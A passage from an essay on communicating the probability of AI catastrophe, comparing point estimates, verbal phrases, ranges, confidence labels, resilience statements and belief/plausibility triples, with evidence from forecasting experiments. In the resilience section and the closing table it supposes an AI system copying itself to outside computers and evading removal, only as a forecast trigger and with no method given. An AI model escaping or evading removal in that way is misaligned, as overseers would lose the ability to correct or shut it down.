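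Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a misleading number may be an argument for giving numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor take this to show that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But the experts were bewildered because Khan had given a figure. If she had said only that she was optimistic, they would have assumed she meant a much lower probability.

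They object to governments basing policy on these figures, but not to forecasters publishing them. They also want forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers. An executive who says "non-zero" gives neither a number nor an explanation, so this argument does little to justify that answer.

### Putting a gut feeling into numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning that AI will cause human extinction, but he has long advised against making up probabilities. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote, "Numbers should come from numbers." He argued that the brain's own ways of handling uncertainty often work better than explicit figures. For example, a baseball player who tried to calculate a probability for every place the ball might land would drop it. He advised people with no numerical method against translating a gut feeling into a figure like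 "one in a thousand", because doing so adds error and makes the feeling seem more reliable than it is.

His main example was a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had argued that the machine could not destroy the world. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contained an error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it did. Multiplying the two gives at least a one in a million chance of disaster.

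Yudkowsky agreed that the physicists might be wrong. He objected to the figures because he thought the speaker would have given the same ones whatever the physicists had published. A new safety paper couldn't have lowered them, since it might contain an error too. This suggests asking anyone who gives a p(doom) what evidence would change it, since a person who can't think of any is probably reporting a mood.

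Yudkowsky's advice makes sense only if a gut feeling works better when people leave it alone. That is plausible for a baseball player, who has caught thousands of balls, finds out within seconds whether each attempt worked, and doesn't have to tell anyone where the ball will land. But nobody has practised predicting AI catastrophes, and other people need to know what the experts expect. An unspoken feeling might guide Yudkowsky's own decisions well, but a government can't use it until he expresses it, and the word "probably" translates the feeling just as "70%" does.

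The rule is also too strict for ordinary forecasting. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project and the Canadian intelligence analysts relied largely on judgement, but their numbers were still informative.

A second experiment by Friedman and colleagues gives Yudkowsky's advice better support. They asked officials and online participants about foreign affairs, including whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. People who used percentages had worse Brier scores, by 14% among officials and 11% among online participants, mainly because they were overconfident. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the phrases. Someone who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas "very likely" would have covered 80%.

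The size of the gap depends on what the researchers took each phrase to mean. When they used the average meanings that Mosteller and Youtz had collected, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for the online participants. Among people who scored better than the median, numbers and phrases did not differ significantly.

This is the best experimental evidence for discouraging off-the-cuff numbers, but it doesn't support using "serious risk" or "non-zero" instead. The participants who used words chose from a fixed, ordered list of seven phrases, which the researchers could convert into probabilities. Training also seems to help. In a later study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

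### p(doom) as a badge

By his own account, Yudkowsky spent two decades telling people at parties to stop exchanging made-up dates for when advanced AI would arrive, but they then started exchanging p(doom) numbers instead. In a later thread, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he makes five objections to the term. Most of them are reasons to give a better answer rather than to decline to answer.

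| Objection | What a speaker could do about it |
|---|---|
| The risk depends on what people do | Give a separate number for each course of action |
| People with the same number may have very different reasons | Explain the reasons |
| Forcing a feeling into a number may distort it | Give a rough number, or none |
| Most people have no training in giving probabilities | Get some training, or decline |
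| The number works like a "weird astrological sign" | Stop using it to show which side one is on |

An example illustrates the first two objections. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance of a treaty that halts the development of superintelligence. She puts the risk of extinction at 2% with the treaty and 60% without it, so her p(doom) is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60% = 31%. David thinks the treaty would make no difference and puts the risk at 31% either way. They would give an interviewer the same number, though Clara should campaign for the treaty and David has no reason to. *Don't focus on updating P doom* similarly argues that policymakers and engineers can't work out what to do differently from a change in the number.

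Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. The answer reveals more about how someone thinks the world works than a probability does, but Clara would still need her 2% to give one. One reply to the thread points out that a policy might reduce the risk to 50%, 10% or 1%, and it is unclear which of these would count as preventing extinction.

The astrological comparison has support from both sides of the debate about AI risk. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which is sympathetic to worries about AI, calls the term a "shibboleth", a password that shows who belongs to a group. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not sympathetic, also think that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. If they are right, some people may try to fit in by reporting a higher or lower figure than they believe.

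Switching to words wouldn't stop people from using talk of risk to show loyalty to a side. They can do that with labels like "doomer" and "accelerationist", or by calling the risk "grave" or "negligible". *In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that the term has bad social effects, but argues that they would occur even if nobody stated explicit probabilities.

### Vague words for vague knowledge

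Wallsten and Budescu defend phrases on more principled grounds. They think the way people express uncertainty should match how precise that uncertainty is. The chance of drawing a red ball from an urn whose contents are known is precise, while the chance of a war is vague. By this standard, a single number would be wrong for AI catastrophe because it looks more exact than anyone's knowledge, and a vague phrase would be more honest.

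The argument against false precision works only if a vague phrase shows listeners how vague the speaker's knowledge is, and it generally doesn't. When a researcher calls catastrophe "unlikely", listeners can't tell whether the researcher has a firm estimate of 20% and prefers words, or has no idea where between 1% and 40% the probability lies. Wallsten and Budescu themselves note that a numerical range shows both roughly where the probability is and how imprecise the judgement is. They say words carry richer shades of meaning. This is a real advantage, but some of those shades, such as the way "unlikely" draws attention to an event not happening, make phrases misleading. So the argument supports giving a range rather than a phrase.

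On average, people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990) called this the "preference paradox" in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, and two other studies, from 1988 and 1993, found the same pattern. Words take less effort to produce, and a speaker who uses them is harder to prove wrong. Numbers are more useful to the listener, who has to decide what to do.

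A speaker's sense that a phrase fits the evidence is weak evidence that the phrase helps listeners. In the AI debate, the speakers are nearly always laboratory executives and the listeners are the public. An executive who asked a surgeon about the risk of dying in an operation would probably not be satisfied with "not zero".

Listeners sometimes make more consistent decisions when they are given words instead of numbers. *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal* (González-Vallejo and Wallsten, 1992) reports an experiment in which six people estimated the chances of various events in both words and numbers, and 60 others used these estimates to choose between lotteries and to bid for them. With numbers, people often chose one lottery but offered more money for the other, an inconsistency called preference reversal. This happened significantly less often with words. That is an advantage,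 but it doesn't show that listeners understood the words correctly, because someone who misunderstands "unlikely" in the same way every time will also be consistent.

### When vagueness helps

Economists have asked whether vagueness could ever help two people who want the same thing. *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and chooses one of a limited number of words, which the listener then acts on. Lipman first wrote the paper, whose entire abstract is "I don't know," in 1999.

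He calls a word precise if it applies to a definite set of cases. "Over six feet tall" is precise, though less informative than "six foot two". By this standard, "unlikely" is precise in an American intelligence report, where it means 20% to 45%, while "very low" in Anthropic's reports is vague.

Lipman proves that when a speaker and listener share the same interests, a vague language can't do better than the best precise one. He represents vagueness as a speaker sometimes using one word and sometimes another for the same fact. The average result of using both words can't be better than the result of always using the better one, so the speaker loses nothing by doing that.

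Suppose a laboratory estimates a risk at 1% in half of cases and 10% in the other half, and a government with the same aims wants to respond differently to each. If "low" always means 1% and "moderate" always means 10%, the government responds correctly every time. If the laboratory also says "low" in a third of the 10% cases, the government will respond wrongly in one case out of six.

Even a small vocabulary can be used precisely. In another of Lipman's examples, a person has only two words to describe a stranger's height to a friend, who must pick the stranger out of three people at an airport. The best approach is to use one word for heights above the median and the other for those below it. The friend then picks the tallest or the shortest person and is right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess.

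Lipman thinks the survival of vague language in every known society shows that the model is missing something, not that people should give up such language. The most likely gap is the assumption that speakers know their own probabilities. Real people, he writes, "have a vague view of the world", and he knows of no model that represents this. The proof therefore doesn't refute Wallsten and Budescu, but it limits what they can conclude, because a speaker whose belief is a definite range, such as 1% to 20%, would do best to state that range.

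Lipman also suggests that vague terms may help people deal with events they can't foresee. Contracts require a party to act "with all due speed" because nobody can list every situation in advance. This could justify defining AI catastrophe loosely, since the worst outcome may be one nobody has imagined, but it is much less clear why it would justify stating the probability of catastrophe loosely.

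Experiments have not found much benefit from vagueness for listeners or readers either. *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness* (Green and van Deemter, 2018) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones that tried to separate the effect of vagueness itself from the effects of other features that vague expressions tend to have. The new experiments used expressions that pick out an object, though, not probability phrases.

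The theory changes when the speaker and listener want different things. Suppose a laboratory believes that a model carries a 3% risk, expects regulators to ban the model if they hear that figure, and thinks a ban would be excessive. It may then give a false number or say nothing. But it may be willing to warn of "some risk" if it expects a milder response to that wording. Lipman cites research showing that noisy communication can help people share information in such conflicts, so a vague warning may be better for the public than a false number or silence.

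However, a company can use "some risk" to hide a 30% estimate, and the further its interests are from the public's, the more it gains by doing so. AI laboratories share the public's interest in human survival, but not necessarily its interest in strict regulation or slower releases. Outsiders who hear a vague phrase can't tell whether the speaker is uncertain, giving a cautious warning, or hiding a high estimate.

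### Kent's exception for "possible"

Kent demanded that analysts give odds, but he made an exception for important events whose odds they can't estimate, which he said they should describe only as "possible." AI catastrophe fits this exception if its odds are impossible to estimate, but not if they are only difficult to estimate.

Kent set a high standard for calling an estimate "impossible". His essay opens with an officer briefing others on a foreign airfield. The officer knows that the airfield exists and is almost certain that it is military. Nobody can know whether the foreign government will lengthen the runway, because it may not have decided. Even so, Kent would let the officer say that it "probably" will. He also thought there was enough evidence to give odds on the attack on Yugoslavia, although Soviet leaders may not have decided about that either.

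AI catastrophe also depends on decisions people haven't made and systems nobody has built, but by Kent's standard this doesn't by itself make an estimate impossible. He thought impossible estimates were rare, and that most of the hard ones were "difficult but not impossible". He also didn't expect much precision, since his chart had only five levels. Someone who has studied AI for years and is confident that the risk is below 20%, or above it, can already say more than "possible".

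Some people may honestly be unable to give a number. If a researcher finds arguments for 1% and for 60% about equally convincing, no single level on Kent's chart fits, and "possible" is a fair description. But only readers who know Kent's rule will understand the word that way. Kent admitted that in ordinary speech people also use "possible" for a low probability, anywhere below 20%, 30% or 40%, and "non-zero" is ambiguous in the same way. The researcher would do better to say "it could happen, and I can't estimate the odds". Lila Ibrahim came close to this when she said that the risk was not zero and that anything more would be a guess.

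Kent also warned that officials would start to ignore the word "possible" if analysts used it for trivial matters. Companies weaken "could" in the same way when they list dozens of things that could go wrong, from lawsuits to human extinction.

He also described what his office did when officials insisted on numbers that analysts couldn't supply, such as the types and performance of China's long-range missiles several years ahead. The analysts gave figures but called them assumptions for planning, not estimates. They once printed a warning in red across the tables themselves, in case someone separated them from the cautions in the text.

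An AI laboratory could similarly say that it doesn't know the risk of catastrophe but is planning its safeguards as if the risk were 5%. Readers could then check whether the safeguards were adequate for a risk of that size, though they would not learn what the laboratory believes. Kent's red ink would also be useful for p(doom) figures, which journalists often repeat without the speaker's caveats.

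### Declining to answer and having no view

A person can refuse to state a probability and still have one in mind. Neel Nanda said that he wasn't confident in his answer, which suggests that he had one. In his post advising against made-up numbers, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be substantially more alarmed by a lottery with a one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider. He gave no probability for the collider, but he ranked its danger below the lottery's.

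He also noticed that this ranking was hard to justify, because he didn't think he could make a million statements as well supported as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He left the conflict unresolved because he thought changing a number just to be consistent wouldn't make it more accurate. So a comparison can reveal that someone has a view without showing that the view is a good one.

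Actions imply rankings too, but often loose ones. If people pay to reduce a risk and think the money well spent, they must believe that

probability of the catastrophe ≥ cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × harm of the catastrophe)

Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, so extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and believes a programme would remove a tenth of the risk.

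| Cost of the programme | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | About 1 in 800,000 |
| $100 billion | About 1 in 8,000 |
| $1 trillion | About 1 in 800 (0.125%) |
| $10 trillion | About 1 in 80 (1.25%) |

A government that spends $1 billion to reduce the risk has shown only that it doesn't consider the risk absurdly small. Its officials might believe 0.001% or 50%. A larger sacrifice reveals more, but any probability inferred from it still depends on how much the government values lives and how well it expects the programme to work. Similarly, a researcher might work on AI safety instead of pandemics because they think an AI catastrophe is more likely, or only because they think it would be worse, because fewer people are working on it, or because they are better at computer science than biology.

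Going ahead with a risky project implies an upper limit on how large the people running it think the risk is. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and cares about everyone affected must believe that the benefits outweigh the expected harm. But the limit applies only to the risk that the laboratory adds. An executive who thinks a rival would build the same model anyway could put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still think that continuing does little harm.

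People who reject the numbers have usually ranked the risk as well. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk is "negligible", and a government can justify such policies without an estimate. But they also oppose restricting AI development and expect restrictions to increase the risk. A reader pointed out below their essay that if the estimates are unreliable, policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor give a clue to how they see the scale when they write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their threshold for that label near 0.015%. That figure is far more informative than "negligible", though it isn't their own estimate of the risk.

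An interviewer could get a similar answer from someone who dislikes p(doom) by asking whether an AI catastrophe this century is more likely than rolling two sixes with two dice (about 3%), and whether it is more likely than rolling five sixes with five dice (about 0.01%). Someone who answers "no" and then "yes" has placed the risk between 0.01% and 3% without stating a number. Someone who can't answer either question has a much better claim to Kent's exception.

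## Ranges, confidence statements and other formats between a number and a phrase

Answers to the dice questions produce a range, but a speaker can also state one directly. Another option is to give a single number and say how good the evidence is, how much the number might change, or how much of the question nobody understands. Researchers have tested ranges and confidence statements on readers, but have hardly tested the other formats.

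### What a range can mean

When Geoffrey Hinton says "10% to 20%", listeners can interpret the range in several ways:

- He rules out anything below 10% or above 20%.
- He thinks the best estimate probably lies between them, but wouldn't be amazed if it were 5%.
- He is reporting the views of several people, each of whom may be quite sure of one figure.
- He has given different figures on different days.

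Most quantities, such as the number of unemployed people, have a true value that somebody could in principle find out, and a range shows where that value might lie. A one-off event will either happen or not, so a range of probabilities describes the speaker's state of mind. Suppose Anna finds an argument for 1% and an argument for 29% equally convincing, while Ben can't decide between 14% and 16%. Both should bet as if the risk were 15%, the average of each person's two figures. But Anna has much more to gain from finding out which argument is right, and a listener who hears only "15%" from each of them can't tell.

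A range that covers disagreement between experts is harder to use. In the 2023 project, the skeptics' figure was 0.12% and the concerned experts' figure was 20%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%. A reader who sees only "0.12% to 20%" has no way to choose between these midpoints, and may not notice that possibly nobody in either group believes either one.

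### How readers interpret ranges

Readers have to guess which values inside a range are more likely. In a 2015 experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues, most people either treated all values as equally likely or favoured the middle, while a few thought the ends were the most likely. EFSA notes that people answered similarly whether the range described a temperature or the probability of an event. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level reduced the guesswork.

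People's guesses about which values in a range are most likely also depend on what they already believe. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) studied this with ranges for global warming in *Seeing What You Want to See*. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people who accepted climate change tended to favour the middle or higher values, while those who accepted it less tended to treat the values as equally likely or favour the lower ones. Skill with numbers and reasoning ability didn't explain the difference. It shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, and in one case a graph eliminated it.

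If this carries over to AI, a range could leave both a worried reader and a sceptical one feeling confirmed. Suppose a laboratory puts a risk at "1% to 20%". A reader who thinks 1% is the most likely value, and higher values steadily less likely, would expect about 7%. A reader who thinks 20% is the most likely, and lower values steadily less likely, would expect about 14%. That gap is smaller than the one "unlikely" can produce, and adding a best estimate to the range would reduce it further.

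Some readers take the top of a range as the true value. Johnson and Slovic told Americans that their cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water was most likely 1 in a million, but could be zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half the respondents thought the highest figure was correct. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites one later study that supported this result and another with mixed effects.

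A range can also be more worrying than its midpoint. Han and colleagues held focus groups with 48 American adults, most of whom found a colon cancer risk "somewhere between 5% and 13%" more worrying than a risk of 9%. In a follow-up experiment, a written range again increased worry, but a range on a bar graph reduced it. A further experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph, so it isn't clear how much the format matters.

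### Whether ranges cost the speaker trust

Experts often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All the participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

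| | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either kind of trust, but the verbal caveat lowered both. When the researchers pooled the first four experiments, they found that ranges slightly reduced trust in the number and verbal caveats reduced it almost four times as much. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a live article. Those who read that unemployment was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

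Forecasts of AI catastrophe need much wider ranges than these. The third experiment is more relevant because the top of its range, 215,000, was almost 13 times the bottom, 17,000. People who saw this range beside the central figure of 116,000 trusted the number about as much as people who saw 116,000 alone. Trust was lower among people who saw only the range, which is how Hinton gives his estimate.

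In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the unemployment figure was. If someone widens "5% to 15%" to "2% to 30%", many readers may therefore notice only that there is a range.

These experiments concerned official statistics about the present, which people know are based on counting. Earlier studies of environmental hazards are closer to the AI case, and their results were more mixed. Between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. An AI company that gives a wide range for the danger from its own product might well meet more suspicion than a statistics office.

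Van der Bles and colleagues found little sign of the bias that Dieckmann and colleagues found. In an experiment on immigration figures, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the number, but not how they reacted to the added uncertainty. The two results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions, and a person can trust a range and still assume that the truth lies at the end they prefer.

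### Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences

A speaker can also state the likelihood and then say how well founded it is. American intelligence agencies require analysts to explain both. In Directive 203, ODNI says that confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. They should also, where appropriate, name developments that would change the judgement.

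The IPCC uses separate terms for confidence and likelihood. Its five confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and depend on the evidence and how well it agrees. Unlike the likelihood terms, they have no numerical ranges, so "medium confidence" does not mean a probability of 50%.

Likelihood and confidence are hard to keep apart. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, gives an example with two imaginary countries, Sylvania and Freedonia. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and express moderate confidence in that judgment, but "almost certainly" doesn't make sense with low confidence, because nobody should be almost certain on weak evidence.

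The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale, where many estimates of AI catastrophe lie. A laboratory that puts a risk at 0.01% but has low confidence in its argument should explain why its doubts don't raise the estimate. An extreme probability can be justified without knowing the details if other evidence supports it. A person who knows nothing about a particular lottery ticket can still be sure from past draws that it will probably lose, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophe.

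American agencies have struggled with confidence labels for decades. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tested percentages along with letters that showed how much the analyst trusted the source material, but it dropped the pilot. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the term. Most agencies settled on "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria, and analysts seem to have chosen "moderate" for most reports. Senior officials complained that they couldn't follow sentences that mixed confidence and likelihood. Since 2015 the directive has required analysts to state the two in separate sentences. This was meant to fix the problem, but the National Intelligence University found that the confusion continued.

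"Confidence" can mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, separate the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinions that reasonable people could hold, and how much the estimate would change in response to new information. Experts might all put a risk near 5% on the basis of one weak study, in which case the range of opinion is narrow but the evidence is unreliable. In the paper's first experiment, each of the three affected national security professionals' views of high-stakes decisions differently. In the second, inexperienced forecasters could consistently distinguish them. So readers can use this information, but a single label such as "moderate confidence" doesn't provide it.

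In *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (2021), Padilla, Powell and colleagues tested how people use a single confidence label. They asked 90 people to decide whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru on cold nights. Sending blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000, so it made sense to send them whenever the chance of freezing was above 1 in 6. Participants first saw a graph of forecast temperatures, and later saw similar graphs with a note that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence.

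People were more willing to send blankets when the stated confidence was lower. This is reasonable, because a forecaster who may be wrong could be underestimating the cold. But about half the participants barely changed their decisions, and they couldn't tell from "low confidence" how much to change them. A second experiment with another 90 people also found that lower confidence made people more cautious. Confidence labels have the same weakness as "unlikely" unless the writer explains what they mean. "Low confidence, because we tested only two models" is more useful than "low confidence" alone, because a reader can look at the tests.

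### How far a number could move

Some forecasters handle weak evidence by giving their best number and then saying how far it could move. They are describing the estimate's resilience. An estimate is resilient if new evidence or more thought would be unlikely to change it much.

The 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads is resilient, but a 50% guess that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper is not, because a minute with an atlas will move it to nearly 0% or 100%. Rounding a number, or replacing it with "maybe", does not tell a listener how resilient it is. Supporters of this format therefore think people should keep a figure like 12% even when they are very unsure of it, and add something like "another week's work could halve or double it".

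The second half of such a statement has to be consistent with the first. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The forecaster would raise this to 30% if, by the end of 2028, an AI system copied itself to outside computers and evaded removal for a month, and would otherwise lower it to 5%. If q is the probability of the escape, the two possible future estimates must average out to the present one:

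q × 30% + (1 − q) × 5% = 10%

This gives q = 20%. If the forecaster thinks the escape has a 60% chance, the numbers are inconsistent, and the estimate should already be 20%. An interviewer can discover the inconsistency by asking one extra question, long before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen.

Resilience matters most to someone deciding whether to wait. A government might be willing to restrict AI development if the risk were above 15%. If the 10% estimate is resilient, the government will learn almost nothing by waiting until 2029, so it may as well decide now. If the estimate could become 30% or 5%, waiting could change the decision, although it may also be dangerous.

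Statements about resilience have two drawbacks. Listeners may take a figure like 12% for a measurement and forget the rest of the statement. Forecasters must also predict how their own views will change, which people may be bad at. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) give some reason for optimism, since their participants could distinguish responsiveness to new information from other kinds of confidence. But that falls short of showing that the public would understand "10%, but it could easily double".

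### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further and argues that one probability is the wrong tool when ignorance is the main problem. Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. There are then three reasonable answers to questions about the next roll:

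- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side in six definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
- **Probability** is 1/3, or about 33%, if the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

Unlike ordinary degrees of belief, Lohn's Beliefs that something will and won't happen needn't add up to 1. His Belief in a star is 1/6 and his Belief in a blank is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. In another of his examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation is no evidence either way.

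Lohn writes these judgements as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For a star, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other figures follow from them:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

An expert who says "25%" could have very different things in mind.

| Certainty of catastrophe, certainty of none, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
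|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert in the top row understands the situation completely and thinks the outcome comes down to chance, with a one-in-four probability of catastrophe. An expert in the bottom row knows almost nothing, and the little evidence there is weighs three to one against catastrophe. A policymaker might prepare for the danger in the first case and fund research in the second.

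Lohn also shows that the two sides in the 2023 project could, in theory, agree about the evidence for catastrophe. Skeptics with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would have a probability of 0.1%, and concerned experts with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would have one of 25%. Both have a belief of 0.0005, so they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think they did agree about the evidence for catastrophe, because the groups gave different reasons. The concerned experts pointed out that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

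The probability in the bottom row of the table depends heavily on Lohn's formula, which leaves out the ignorance and uses only the ratio of C to N. It would be just as reasonable to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which would keep the top row at 25% but raise the bottom row to 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The formula also gives odd results when there is no evidence against an event. Lohn suggests that some experts who say 25% may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], but his formula turns that into a probability of 100%.

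Combining experts' estimates requires more choices. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, the standard method, Dempster's rule, gives about 4%. In the same case, Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as further ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

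Lohn also admits that Belief and Plausibility are, like probabilities, "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be sceptical of them too. An expert who can't justify 25% is unlikely to be able to justify 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Forecasters have also had more practice with probabilities. Lohn answers that the main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

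Nobody has tested how readers understand "belief" and "plausible" in the context of AI risk. Lohn considers it an advantage that these words are familiar. Research on "possible" and "likely" suggests that familiarity is a disadvantage, because people already have their own meanings for familiar words. A headline saying that extinction is "99.7% plausible" would terrify many people, although it means only that there is hardly any evidence against extinction.

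Statements like [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] are also very hard to test, because they are compatible with almost any outcome and almost any frequency. In effect, they are a numerical version of Kent's "possible". They improve on the word because they distinguish someone who doesn't know from someone who thinks the probability is low. But Lohn's simplest proposal would make the same distinction without the arithmetic. He recommends that policymakers still ask for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

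### "AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe" in each format

To rewrite this sentence, a speaker first has to define the event and the date. Here, "the event" means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, within a five-year period that ends by 31 December 2050. People could still argue about what counts as "directly", for example in a war that an AI system helped to start. But unlike extinction, this event would leave survivors who could score the forecast.

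The table assumes a speaker whose best estimate is 10%. The other figures are invented to be consistent with it.

| Format | Rewritten sentence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined phrase | "There is a serious risk of the event." | Whether the event happens, but not whether the speaker judged its probability well |
| Point estimate | "The probability of the event is 10%." | Whether later estimates are consistent with this one, and how it scores alongside the speaker's other forecasts |
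| Range with a best estimate | "My estimate is 10%. I am 90% sure that the median of a panel of trained forecasters would be between 3% and 25%." | All of that, and whether a real panel's median falls in the range |
| Likelihood and confidence | "The probability is 10%. My confidence is low, because I rely on a theoretical argument and on tests of much weaker systems." | Whether the argument holds, and whether tests of stronger systems support it |
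| Resilience | "The probability is 10%. I will raise it to 30% if an AI system escapes and evades removal for a month by the end of 2028, and otherwise lower it to 5%." | Whether the escape happens, and whether the speaker then changes the estimate as promised |
| Belief and plausibility | "My certainty that the event will happen is 2%, my certainty that it won't is 18%, and the other 80% is ignorance." | Whether the evidence on each side seems to deserve these figures, and whether they match the speaker's stated probability |

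The speaker could also use a defined phrase. On the American intelligence scale, a 10% chance is "very unlikely (5–20%)", so the speaker could honestly call the event both very unlikely and a serious risk.

The range in the table comes with a description of what it covers, which "3% to 25%" alone would lack. This makes it the quickest version to check, since someone could assemble a panel within weeks. Checking the resilience version takes until the end of 2028, and a reader with only the point estimate may have to wait until 2050.
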